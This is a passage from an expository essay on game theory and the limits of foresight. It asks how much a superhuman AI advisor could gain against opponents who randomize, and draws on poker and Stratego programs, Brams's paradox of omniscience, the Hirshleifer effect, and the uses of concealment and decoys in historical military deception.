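| The odds | 75% | 0.75 |
| The draw, and the guard is aware of this | 100% | 1.00 |
| The draw, and the guard is unaware of this | 75% | 1.50 |

Foreseeing the draw is worth an extra 0.75 while the foresight stays secret, but only 0.25 once the guard finds out. The guard might find out soon, because an attacker using the best mix without foresight would succeed in about 63% of attacks, and so would succeed ten times in a row less than 1% of the time.

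The predictor might work out the draw from the mechanism that produces it. Computers often make random-looking choices by stretching a short random number, called a seed, into a long sequence. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, calculate how much a player can lose by doing this. Suppose Vera plays 100 rounds of matching pennies but bases all her choices on only 20 coin tosses, and the predictor knows her method.

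1. The 20 tosses can come out in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. The predictor lists the sequence of heads and tails that each would lead Vera to show.
2. In each round, it guesses whatever the majority of the remaining sequences predict.
3. It then crosses out every sequence that was wrong about that round. A wrong guess means that the majority was wrong, so at least half the sequences go.

After at most 20 wrong guesses, only one sequence is left, and the predictor wins every remaining round. Budinich and Fortnow prove that the predictor does even better on average, gaining at least 0.8 per round, or about 90 wins and 10 losses. In general, a player who lacks random bits for a fraction γ of the rounds can lose at least γ per round.

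The list doubles in length with every extra toss, so no real computer could make it for a seed of a few hundred bits. Budinich and Fortnow show that when both players are limited to feasible computation, a short seed can be almost as good as true randomness if and only if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that they exist. If they don't, a predictor with feasible computing power could profit from any opponent who used fewer random bits than there were rounds, according to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015).

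An advisor that instantly worked out everything its information implied could predict any seeded generator whose method it knew, once it had seen enough of the output. A real advisor might be far more intelligent than any person and still be unable to do the computation this requires. Vera can avoid the problem by using a source of randomness that has no seed to find, such as a coin tossed before every round or a hardware generator that measures electrical noise or radioactive decay.

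The same reasoning applies to a state that might use an advisor to find an enemy's mobile missile launchers. Suppose each launcher has ten shelters, its crew picks one every night by rolling a ten-sided die, and the attacker can strike four of the ten. An advisor that knows this procedure perfectly gives the attacker a 40% chance of hitting any given launcher, no better than picking four shelters blindly. For 20 launchers, the chance of hitting them all is about one in 90 million. To do better, the advisor needs evidence of where the launchers went after the roll, such as tracks or radio signals, so the defender also has to hide the launchers or build decoys.

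### A poker program that almost nobody could exploit

Finding the best mix is much harder in a game like poker. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player version with fixed bet sizes, has more than 300 trillion situations in which a player must make a decision. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that their program, Cepheus, had essentially solved this version.

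Cepheus learned by playing against itself. After each pass through the game, it calculated for every situation how much better each action would have done than its current strategy. It then shifted its play toward the actions that would have gained the most. The 1,579 passes took 200 computers 68.5 days.

A strategy's exploitability is the most that a perfect opponent could gain against it per round, beyond the value of the game. For Vera's strategy in matching pennies, it is |2r − 1|. For Cepheus, it is 0.000986 big blinds per game, where the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes. The perfect opponent knows every probability in Cepheus's strategy, but not its cards or its next random choice.

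At 200 games an hour for 12 hours a day, such an opponent would win about 2.4 big blinds a day on average. Luck moves the result of a single game by about 5 big blinds. After 70 years at this rate, the perfect opponent would still have about a one-in-20 chance of being behind.

Cepheus also beats people without trying to predict them. Visitors to a website played more than 3.5 million games against it over two years and lost an average of 0.17 big blinds per game. Many were probably casual players, but even the best fifth of the regular visitors lost 0.087 per game, more than the 0.05 that a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent. They lost because poker, unlike matching pennies, has many options that are simply mistakes. If the guard game had a third target worth 0.5, attacking it would be a mistake too. The guard could leave that target unprotected, and anyone who attacked it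 would gain 0.5 instead of 0.75.

An equilibrium strategy is safe, but as *AlphaExploitem* (2026) explains, it gives up the extra winnings available from an opponent who isn't playing one. If Vera shows heads 60% of the time, a player who tosses a coin wins nothing from her on average, while one who always shows heads wins an average of 0.2 per round. But if Vera notices, she can switch to tails and win 1 every round. A good predictor could take that risk more often, because it would have a better idea of when she was about to switch.

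### Larger games with hidden information

More recently, researchers have built programs that beat the best human players at games with far more hidden information than poker. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game.

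| Game | Human opponent | Program's wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Most decorated player in history | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Generals.io | One of the two strongest players | 189 | 67 | 0 |
| Generals.io | The other | 32 | 18 | 0 |

These margins are large, but the humans still won some games. Sokota and colleagues note that strong Stratego play requires so much randomizing that competent players beat top players more often than they would in chess. A player who bluffs or gambles on a hidden piece will sometimes get lucky, however skilled the opponent is.

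The Stratego match also tested whether Ataraxos could be exploited. The human champion, Pim Niemeijer, knew that the program would not adapt to his play. He had 20 games over three weeks to find a weakness, and was paid extra for each win or draw. He didn't find one he could use reliably, but a perfect opponent might. A good record is weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit, as computer poker shows. Before Cepheus, the top poker programs beat one another by tiny margins, yet a perfect opponent could have won much more from some of them than from others. Researchers calculated exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from Cepheus, but Stratego is far too large for that calculation.

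Zhang and Sandholm's experiments also show that randomizing more isn't always better. A strong player has to randomize to some extent, they explain, because an opponent who learned a fixed strategy could easily exploit it. But Obscuro chooses from at most its three most probable moves, and considers more than one only when it calculates that this is safe. It scored 70% against a version of itself without these restrictions. The likely reason is that its calculated probabilities are approximate, so the moves it would rarely play are often mistakes.

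### Do people randomize well?

People are poor at choosing randomly without dice or a computer. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine at Bell Laboratories to play matching pennies against their colleagues. According to *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020), Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether the opponent had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed their choice in between. If the opponent had repeated their choice the last two times the current situation arose, or changed it both times, the machine predicted that they would do the same again. Otherwise it played at random.

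Hagelbarger's machine used a more complicated version of the same idea. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or 53.3%, an average gain of 0.065 per round. That edge is small, but chance would almost never produce it over so many rounds.

The machines were exploitable too, because a predictor that relies on patterns can develop patterns of its own, which a better predictor can find. When their builders connected them, Shannon's simpler machine beat Hagelbarger's by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues recreated both in software and got almost the same result over 100 rounds. They then wrote a program that searched the whole game for repeated patterns, and it beat both machines.

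Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) report in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* that a later program beat 27 of 30 volunteers. The program assumes that people think a limited number of steps ahead. For example, one player may expect the opponent to repeat the last move, while another expects the opponent to be making that same prediction. The program estimates how many steps a person is using and how that number tends to change after a win or a loss. Tian and colleagues note that programs for rock-paper-scissors similarly rely on people's habits.

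Professionals seem to do better, at least in situations they have practised. In 2001 the economists Mark Walker and John Wooders found that players in major tennis matches won points about equally often whichever side they served to. The best mix requires this, since a player who won more often on one side should serve there more. But the players alternated between sides too often for their choices to be random. Two years later, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that professional footballers' penalty kicks passed tests for both equal success rates and randomness.

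Anyone with a random device doesn't need this skill. In *Mind Reader*, an MIT student project by Satat, a program combined 26 simple predictors, including some based on Shannon's and Hagelbarger's machines. When a computer chose the opponent's moves at random, the program guessed wrong half the time, and a race to 500 points lasted 997 of a possible 999 rounds. The computer may have generated its moves from a seed, but the program had no way to find it.

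A superhuman advisor would therefore gain most from opponents who can't randomize or don't realize they need to. A general who chooses between two roads by instinct is probably about as predictable as the volunteers. Tossing a coin would make the general less predictable, but the decision may be hard to justify if the troops are ambushed.

### Why rational players may never learn to predict each other

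An opponent can also be unpredictable without meaning to be. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 1999) replaces the money in matching pennies with small gifts. B buys A an ice cream cone if both pennies show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the pennies differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's, and they play once a day.

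In ordinary matching pennies, two rational players can each know that the other is choosing heads half the time. They can't foresee the draw, but they know the odds exactly. In the version with gifts, they may never learn even the odds:

1. Each player forecasts the other's next move. A rational player will randomize only if, given that forecast, heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them.
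2. A player's taste for each gift could be any number within some range, so the probability of an exact tie is zero. Both players therefore choose heads or tails for certain.
3. If both forecasts were accurate, each player would know what the other was about to do. But whatever the two choices are, one player would do better by switching.
4. At least one forecast must therefore be badly wrong.

This argument assumes that the players care only about today's gift. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead, and any method of learning from the moves so far. It applies to a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the available actions, with a small random amount added to each payoff before play begins. Each player sees only their own payoffs. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the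 other, meaning that the average squared error of their forecasts never shrinks to zero.

Foster and Young don't say which player will fail. A superhuman advisor might predict its rival correctly every day while the rival never learned to predict it. The theorem also covers only players who learn from each other's moves, not an advisor that found out what B likes to eat some other way, such as by reading B's messages. An outsider may still see regularities. If each player always makes the best reply to how often the other has shown heads, the long-run frequencies in matching pennies approach 50-50, even though the players keep forecasting each other's next move badly.

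A player who can't predict an opponent can still limit losses by tossing a coin to choose each move. If the private amounts change each payoff by at most c from the usual 1 or −1, the player will lose at most c per round on average, whatever the opponent does.

### When the cap is high or doesn't apply

Playing the best mix limits a side's average loss to the value of the game, but that loss can be heavy for a side in a bad position. If one guard has to protect ten targets worth 1 each, an attacker who picks a target at random gains 0.9 on average. An attacker who foresees which target the guard will protect gains 1, only 0.1 more. In the poker game that Cepheus solved, the dealer wins about 0.088 big blinds per game on average when both sides play perfectly, because the dealer has the better position.

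An opponent who doesn't know all the options can lose more than the value of the game. Suppose the guard knows about the targets worth 3 and 1 but has never noticed a back entrance worth 2. The attacker can use it every time and gain 2. If the guard knew about it, he would do best to cover the largest target 60% of the time and the back entrance 40%, and the attacker would gain only 1.2 on average. An advisor that discovered a new weapon or an unknown flaw in a rival's software could win this way without predicting anything the rival did.

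The minimax theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games. With three players, two can combine against the third. Many conflicts also aren't zero-sum. For example, both sides would lose a nuclear war.

In complicated games, people can't work out the best mix. That is why Stratego champions lose so heavily to Ataraxos, even though a strategy that would at least break even on average must exist. They could get much closer to it with a program of their own. Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars to train, and Obscuro runs on an ordinary home computer. Extra thinking time also brings diminishing returns. When Zhang and Sandholm gave one copy of Obscuro twice as long per move as another, the copy with more time scored 56% when the times were an eighth and a sixteenth of a second, but only 52% when they were 16 and 8 seconds. A rival with a good program might therefore lose little to a much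 more powerful one.

That would be harder to achieve outside games. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work for many strategic problems if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Ataraxos could train on millions of simulated positions a second because the rules of Stratego are known exactly. Nobody can simulate a war or a trade dispute that well. In such a conflict, a government whose opponent had a superhuman advisor could still pick a plan at random, but it might not know which plans to include or what odds to give them.

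## Can better foresight leave its owner worse off?

When one guard had to protect two targets, an attacker who could foresee the guard's choice gained less once the guard found out about this foresight, but still did better than an attacker without it. In a two-player zero-sum game, extra information never hurts the player who receives it, because that player can ignore it and play the same mixed strategy as before, which still guarantees the value of the game. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) extends this result to many games with infinitely many options.

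The benefit may stop growing, though. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, Young and Belmonte (2020) imagine an oracle that sometimes tells one player what the other has chosen. In one of their games, the informed player wins 1 from the opponent if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. The winnings in the table follow from these payoffs.

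| Chance that the oracle reveals the opponent's choice | Informed player's average winnings |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Once the oracle answers more than half the time, the opponent's best strategy is to choose A every time. The informed player then wins 1 with or without the oracle, so more answers do no harm but aren't worth paying for.

When the two sides share some interests, the informed player can still ignore the information, but doing so may not help if the opponent has already changed plans because of it.

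### Playing Chicken against a perfect predictor

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each must swerve or drive straight. Suppose Nadia can foresee Carl's choice perfectly, but he can't foresee hers. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Nadia's ranking first.

| | Carl swerves | Carl drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Nadia swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
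| **Nadia drives straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The political scientist Steven Brams (2007), in *Superior Beings*, a book that first appeared in 1983, uses games like this to ask how an all-knowing being would fare against ordinary people. Brams calls the result in Chicken the paradox of omniscience:

1. If Carl swerves, Nadia will foresee it and drive straight, so he will get 2.
2. If Carl drives straight, Nadia will foresee that too. Her best reply is to swerve, because she would rather lose than crash, so he will get 4.
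3. Carl therefore drives straight, and Nadia swerves. He gets his best outcome and she gets her second worst.

If we treat the rankings as payoffs, one equilibrium without foresight has each driver going straight half the time and averaging 2.5. Nadia's foresight prevents any crash, but it lowers her payoff to 2 and raises Carl's to 4. If she would have given way to him anyway, she loses nothing. Her foresight has the same effect as making Carl move first while she watches. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues note in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) that when moving first is an advantage, seeing the first player's move hurts the second player.

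The argument assumes that Carl knows about Nadia's foresight. If he didn't, he might swerve, and she would win. The argument also assumes that she learns his choice while she can still react to it, and that she can't commit in advance to driving straight.

Brams examined all 78 essentially different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams explains in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of the book, that only Chicken and five others give the foreseer's opponent the best outcome in this way. To escape the paradox, Brams proposes letting the players keep changing their moves after their first choices. If both can see where a series of moves and countermoves would lead, they may settle on both swerving. But Brams found a second paradox, affecting six games, in which further moves may not help the foreseer.

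The philosopher Jeff Jordan argues in *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. He and Brams can both be right if a normal game is one in which each player chooses only once, because Brams's solution allows countermoves. Governments in a crisis that lasts for days may have plenty of time for countermoves, unlike two drivers a second from impact.

### How early news can destroy insurance

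Foresight can also do harm when nobody is making threats. People can insure one another only while they don't know who will suffer the loss. Economists call the harm from learning this too early the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971).

*Chapter 2 Information Slides* (2014), a set of lecture slides on game theory, gives an example with two workers, Smith and Jones. Their employer will fire one at random and promote the other. The fired worker will get 0 and the promoted one 100. Both dislike risk, so they agree that whoever is promoted will pay the other 50.

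Suppose each worker's satisfaction from an amount of money is its square root, so that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. The agreement gives each of them a satisfaction of √50, or about 7.1. Without it, each would have an equal chance of a satisfaction of 10 or 0, for an average of 5. If someone announced before they signed which of them would lose the job, the worker about to be promoted would refuse to sign, leaving them with that average of 5. Receiving 25 for certain also gives a satisfaction of 5, so each would be willing to give up as much as half of the promised 50 to prevent the announcement.

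Now suppose only Smith can consult an advisor. If Jones doesn't suspect this, Smith signs only when he is about to be fired, and his average rises to 8.5 while Jones's falls to 3.5. But if Jones knows about the advisor, Smith's willingness to sign reveals that Smith will be fired, so Jones refuses and both average 5. More generally, according to the slides, being poorly informed can make it easier to trade, because other people don't fear superior knowledge. Someone known to have a superhuman advisor might therefore struggle to buy insurance or find anyone to bet against.

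Hirshleifer's model shows why people want foresight that does nothing for the community as a whole. In his example, everyone will have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad, and people can trade claims to corn under either condition. Someone who secretly learns that conditions will be good can trade away their claims to corn under bad conditions, which will be worthless, and end up with 333 units instead of 200. The extra corn comes entirely from other people. If everyone learns that conditions will be good, prices adjust at once and each person still gets 200. People who start with different holdings might even pay an outsider who knows the outcome to keep quiet until they have traded.

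The example leaves out production. If farmers still have time to plant something else, an early warning of a bad year can benefit everyone, and Hirshleifer weighs that gain against the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* describes the same trade-off, in which public information helps people protect themselves but weakens the insurance they can get from one another. *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) shows that better information can make everyone worse off in an economy whose total demand matches that of a single person who owned everything. Smith and Jones lose nothing if they sign before they hear the news.

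### Who knows, and who knows that they know

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a simple game in which information hurts both players. A card is equally likely to be red or black. The first player guesses its colour aloud, and then the second player guesses. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. The first two rows of the table give Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel's results, and the other rows follow from the same rules.

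| Who has seen the card | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |
| The first player, and the second knows this | $2 | $2 |
| The first player, and the second doesn't suspect it | $6 | $0 |
| The second player, and the first knows this | $1 | $4 |

If neither player has seen the card, the second does best by guessing differently from the first, so one of them always wins $6. If the first player is known to have seen it, the second copies the guess and each gets only $2. The first player would be better off not having looked. The second player gains from looking, even openly, because no later player can copy the guess.

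Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study an outsider, the "maven", who doesn't play but has information that matters to the players. They define the maven's power by the set of outcomes that the maven could make the game's only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players, and they use this set to calculate the information's value. In the card game, a maven who threatened to announce the colour could charge each player up to $1 to stay silent. Someone who sold an advisor's answers to several rivals would be in a similar position and might profit from information that didn't help its buyers.

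More information does help everyone in some games. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) proves this for games in which a single combination of payoffs is best for every player. Two rescue teams searching for the same lost child are an example, since neither has any reason to exploit what the other knows. The card game doesn't meet this condition because only one player can win the $6.

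Outside such cases, a general rule is hard to find. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost any game, some small change would give a player more information but a lower payoff, unless the analyst restricts which changes count. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that doing research beforehand can hurt someone who then receives messages from an interested party, even with only two possible situations, two messages and two actions.

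Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2015), in *The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests*, study contests such as lobbying, where more effort raises the chance of winning. Public information gives the contestants more flexibility but makes them less committed to their plans. Whether they gain overall depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises.

### How a foreseer could avoid the trap

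Nadia could win at Chicken by committing before Carl does. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, mention a driver who rips off the steering wheel while the other driver watches. If Nadia did this first, Carl's best reply would be to swerve. Her foresight might even help, because an advisor that predicted that Carl would remove his wheel at noon could tell her to remove hers at 11:59. But if Carl knew about the advisor, he would have a reason to act earlier still, and if both removed their wheels, they would crash.

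She could also decline to look at the forecast, but Carl has to believe that she can't see what he will do. If she only promises to ignore the forecast, he will doubt that she would keep the promise if it meant a crash. A driver can put on a blindfold, but a government that owns an advisor would find it hard to prove that nobody had secretly consulted the advisor.

Foresight that nobody suspects doesn't cause this problem. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games, so they don't isolate the effect of one player learning more. If one player's information improves and everyone else's stays the same, including what they know about that player, the better-informed player can't be worse off in equilibrium. In the card game, looking at the card raises the first player's average payoff from $3 to $6 as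 long as the look stays secret.

### How many conflicts are like Chicken?

Many analysts have interpreted the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of Chicken, according to Brams (2001) in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*. Brams and Kilgour think this interpretation gets American preferences wrong. Their table follows, with the Soviet ranking first.

| Soviet choice | American choice | As Chicken | Brams and Kilgour's version |
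|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the missiles | Blockade | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Withdraw the missiles | Air strike | 2, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Keep the missiles | Blockade | 4, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Keep the missiles | Air strike | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |

Foresight that an opponent knows about hurts an owner who would rather give way than fight, but can help one who would fight. If the Soviets knew that the Americans could foresee their choice, then in Chicken they would keep the missiles, because the Americans would settle for a blockade rather than risk nuclear war. In the other version, the Americans would launch an air strike if the missiles stayed, so the Soviets would do better to withdraw them, and both sides would get their second-best outcome.

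Brams and Kilgour base their version partly on what the participants said. President Kennedy offered to end the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed the missiles, and his brother Robert said the United States would remove them if the Soviets didn't. This is weak evidence, because a government that secretly intended to back down would have had the same reason to make the threat. Brams and Kilgour accept that nobody can verify the rankings.

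Of the 78 games, 57 are conflicts, meaning that no outcome is best for both players. The paradox of omniscience can arise in six of them. In eight others, Brams and Kilgour find that good predictions lead to an outcome better for both sides than the usual equilibrium. They suggest that one of the eight describes Iran and Israel before the 2015 nuclear agreement. On their account, Iran held back because it knew that Israel would probably detect a weapons programme and attack, though they admit that economic sanctions also seem to have mattered. These counts don't show how often real conflicts take each form, but they show that Chicken is not typical of conflicts in general.

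The paradox also requires more accurate foresight as the stakes rise. Suppose Nadia predicts Carl correctly with probability p and always acts on her prediction. With the rankings as payoffs, he does better to drive straight if p is above 50%. If a crash is worth −100 to him instead of 1, he should drive straight only if

4p − 100(1 − p) > 2p + 3(1 − p)

This requires p to be above about 98%. An ordinary intelligence service makes too many mistakes for a rival to risk its survival on being predicted correctly. A superhuman advisor might be accurate enough, so its owner would have more reason to worry about the paradox, at least if rivals believed the advisor was that accurate.

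Standoffs in which both sides face disaster are probably a small share of real conflicts, but a milder version of the problem is common in business. Suppose two firms with no costs choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If one firm can foresee its rival's output and the rival knows this, the rival can produce 6, because the foreseer's best reply is then 3. The foreseer earns 9 and its rival 18. If the firms competed by setting prices, the foreseer could undercut its rival, and foresight would usually be an advantage even if the rival knew about it.

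## How far can concealment and deception blind a superior analyst?

A crew that rolls a die to choose a shelter for its missile launcher gains nothing if a satellite photographs the launcher driving in. Armies therefore try to control what their enemies can see. Denial means keeping true information from an observer, for example by moving the launcher under thick cloud. Deception means feeding the observer false or misleading information, for example by parking a dummy launcher at another shelter. Caddell's *Deception 101* counts only intentional acts that aim at an advantage as deception. Genewein and colleagues list incomplete knowledge and imprecise observation among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence, and an enemy can deliberately make both worse.

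### What a decoy does to the evidence

Suppose an invasion fleet will land at site A or site B, and an analyst starts with even odds. The analyst looks for landing craft in the ports nearest A. They are visible there 80% of the time if A is the true site, and 30% of the time if it isn't, because ports hold landing craft for other reasons too. By Bayes' rule, seeing them changes the odds on A as follows:

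new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if A is true) / (chance of the sign if A is false)

Here the old odds are 1 to 1 and the fraction is 0.8/0.3, so the new odds are about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%. The table shows what happens when the enemy interferes and the analyst knows how.

| What the enemy does | Sign appears if A is true | Sign appears if A is false | Chance of A if the sign appears | Chance of A if it doesn't |
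|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Hides craft near the true site | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Places decoys near the false site | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Places too few decoys | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Hides craft and places decoys | 30% | 80% | 27% | 78% |

An enemy can hide the sign at the true site (denial) or fake it at the false one (decoys). Either can make the sign equally common at both sites, and then no reasoning from it can move the odds from 50%. In the last row, the enemy has overdone the deception, so the sign at one site is now evidence for the other. An analyst who knows this learns about as much as if the enemy had done nothing.

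An analyst who doesn't know about the decoys will do worse, still saying 73% whenever the sign appears, when the right answer is 50%. One who thinks decoys are as likely as not should say 59%. Good reasoning can therefore protect against overconfidence even when it can't recover the lost information.

### A message that no reasoning can read

Cryptography offers an extreme case of denial. A one-time pad is a list of random numbers that only the sender and receiver have. The sender moves each letter of a message forward in the alphabet by the next number on the list, going back to A after Z, and the receiver reverses the shifts. Two different messages can produce the same coded text:

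| Message | Shifts | Coded text |
|---|---|---|
| CALAIS | 5, 19, 2, 11, 24, 7 | HTNLGZ |
| NORWAY | 20, 5, 22, 15, 6, 1 | HTNLGZ |

There are about 309 million possible lists of six shifts, all equally likely. One of them turns CALAIS into HTNLGZ, another turns NORWAY into HTNLGZ, and there is one for every other six-letter message. Intercepting the coded text therefore does not change the odds between Calais and Norway. In 1949, Claude Shannon published a proof that the method is secure even against unlimited computing power.

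The proof requires the numbers to be random, secret, never reused and at least as many as the letters. In the 1940s Soviet suppliers printed some pages of numbers more than once, which let American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages. Most everyday encryption stretches a short key, as Vera stretched her 20 coin tosses, so a perfect reasoner could usually break it given enough coded text.

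A one-time pad hides only the content of a message, so an analyst can still notice that a headquarters sent 400 messages last night instead of the usual 50. Armies are harder to conceal than words, because tanks give off heat, leave tracks and need fuel.

### Two famous successes

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *D-Day's Bodyguard of Lies* recounts how, before invading Normandy in June 1944, the Allies tried to convince Germany that the landing would come later and further north. Calais was the obvious place, since it offered short supply lines and plenty of roads. Hendricks and McAfee's *Feints* describes the methods of the deception, Operation Fortitude. The Allies invented an army group under General George Patton and equipped it with plywood aircraft, rubber landing craft and inflatable tanks. They sent fake coded messages and dropped more bombs on Calais than on Normandy. The British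 also controlled Germany's spies in Britain and could learn which lies had worked by reading German messages.

For weeks after the D-Day landing, German commanders kept strong forces near Calais in case a larger invasion followed. Defense and the National Interest's *Thinking About Deception* uses the case to show that even a great deception can have ambiguous results. For one thing, the Germans had expected a landing near Calais anyway, so it is hard to know how many divisions stayed there because of the deception, Fortitude.

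India relied mainly on concealment, rather than deception, to keep its nuclear tests of May 1998 secret. In 1995 American satellites had spotted preparations at the test site, and American diplomats had shown Indian officials a photograph to press them to stop. The photograph also helped India work out what the satellites could see. Three years later, engineers worked mostly at night, put their vehicles back in the usual places before dawn and covered cables with sand. Scientists visited in army uniform. The tests surprised American intelligence.

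A superior analyst might have avoided part of this failure. According to press reports, satellite pictures taken hours before the first test showed preparations, but nobody looked at them in time. An official review also criticized analysts for assuming that India's new government would think as Americans did, even though the ruling party had promised to acquire nuclear weapons. India could hide the date of the tests, but it could not hide the capability and rivalry that had led one of Tetlock's forecasters to expect them.

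### How often does deception work?

Famous cases can't show how often deception succeeds. In the 1960s the researcher Barton Whaley compiled 68 cases from 1914 to 1968 in which strategic surprise, deception or both opened a war, campaign or major battle. He analysed 67 of them in full. The attacker used deception and achieved surprise in 49, achieved surprise without deception in 11, and tried deception but failed to achieve surprise in 7. So 82% of the surprises involved deception, and 88% of the deceptions coincided with surprise.

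Whaley also compared casualties, adding smaller operations and some that involved neither surprise nor deception. The table leaves out the most extreme results.

| Type of operation | Number | Average enemy casualties for each of the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise and deception | 59 | 6.3 |
| Surprise only | 20 | 2.0 |
| Deception only | 5 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 1.1 |

These figures probably exaggerate the power of deception. Whaley found the cases by looking for surprise and deception in published histories, which may omit feints that the enemy ignored. He also didn't randomly sample the operations with neither surprise nor deception. Commanders who could organize a good deception may also have been more skilled in other ways. The averages also depend heavily on a few mass surrenders. Including the extreme cases raises the ratio for all surprise attacks from 5.3 to 14.5.

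In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington drew a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30–53% of operations. Earlier estimates were above 80%. A random sample is a much better guide to how common deception is, though 40 battles are too few for a precise figure.

Whaley's most encouraging finding for an analyst is that the victim had at least some warning of the attack in every case. But the warnings are much easier to pick out now than at the time, when they came mixed with false ones.

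### Why lies fit what people already believe

Successful deceptions usually reinforce an existing belief. Bayes' rule shows why this is easier than creating a new one. Suppose a false sign would raise a 50% probability to 73%. If the victim already puts the chance of a landing at Calais at 80%, the sign raises it to 91%. If the victim starts at 20%, the same sign raises it only to 40%, and the victim still expects the landing elsewhere.

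A perfect reasoner would share this weakness to some extent, because it too has to start from what it already knows. Expecting a landing at Calais was reasonable. But a perfect reasoner would also consider that the enemy might know Calais was the obvious choice, and it would not explain away contrary reports to protect its pride.

Human analysts often fail to make the best use of the evidence they have. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, recalls that Israel's military intelligence chief was certain in 1973 that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it would. In 1962 the United States went 38 days without flying spy planes over Cuba. With no photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before. Brenner warns that a system trained only on past events would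 tend to repeat the error. A perfect reasoner would have given an unprecedented action some probability, but would still have needed the photographs to be sure.

Deceivers can also exploit false alarms. In Whaley's data, false alarms preceded 17 of 102 surprise attacks but only 3 of 61 operations without surprise. In at least five of the 17, some of the warnings had been correct but the enemy postponed the attack, so good sources lost credibility shortly before it came.

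A better reasoner would judge those sources less harshly, because about 44% of the operations Whaley studied started late. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a source knows the enemy's plans, and the source names a date on which nothing happens. At that rate of delay, the chance that the source knows the plans falls to about 40%, which is still too high for the analyst to ignore its next warning.

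Even a flawless analyst can't make its owner listen. Brenner doubts that AI can overcome closed minds, and points out that in 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack was too improbable. A trusted advisor with a long record of success might persuade such people more often, but it would then be a more valuable target for deception.

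### What must a lie cost to be believed?

An enemy's words alone should not deceive a rational analyst. The economist Vincent Crawford has studied this problem using a game with the same structure as the one in which a guard protects targets worth 3 and 1. If guards believed an attacker who announced an attack on the smaller target, attackers would lie, so a rational guard ignores such announcements. The attacker gains 0.75 on average, the same as it would without speaking.

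Lying can help an attacker if some guards believe the lies. In the table, the attacker doesn't know which kind of guard it faces, and the guards who don't believe the lies respond as well as they can.

| Share of guards who believe the announcement | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.50 |
| 100% | 3.00 |

If up to 25% of guards are believers, the rational guards can cover the larger target often enough to make up for them. Above 25%, the rational guards cover the larger target every time and lose nothing, but the attacker profits from the believers. In Crawford's fuller analysis, rational players likewise sometimes protect everyone from liars, and otherwise avoid being fooled themselves while liars exploit the rest.

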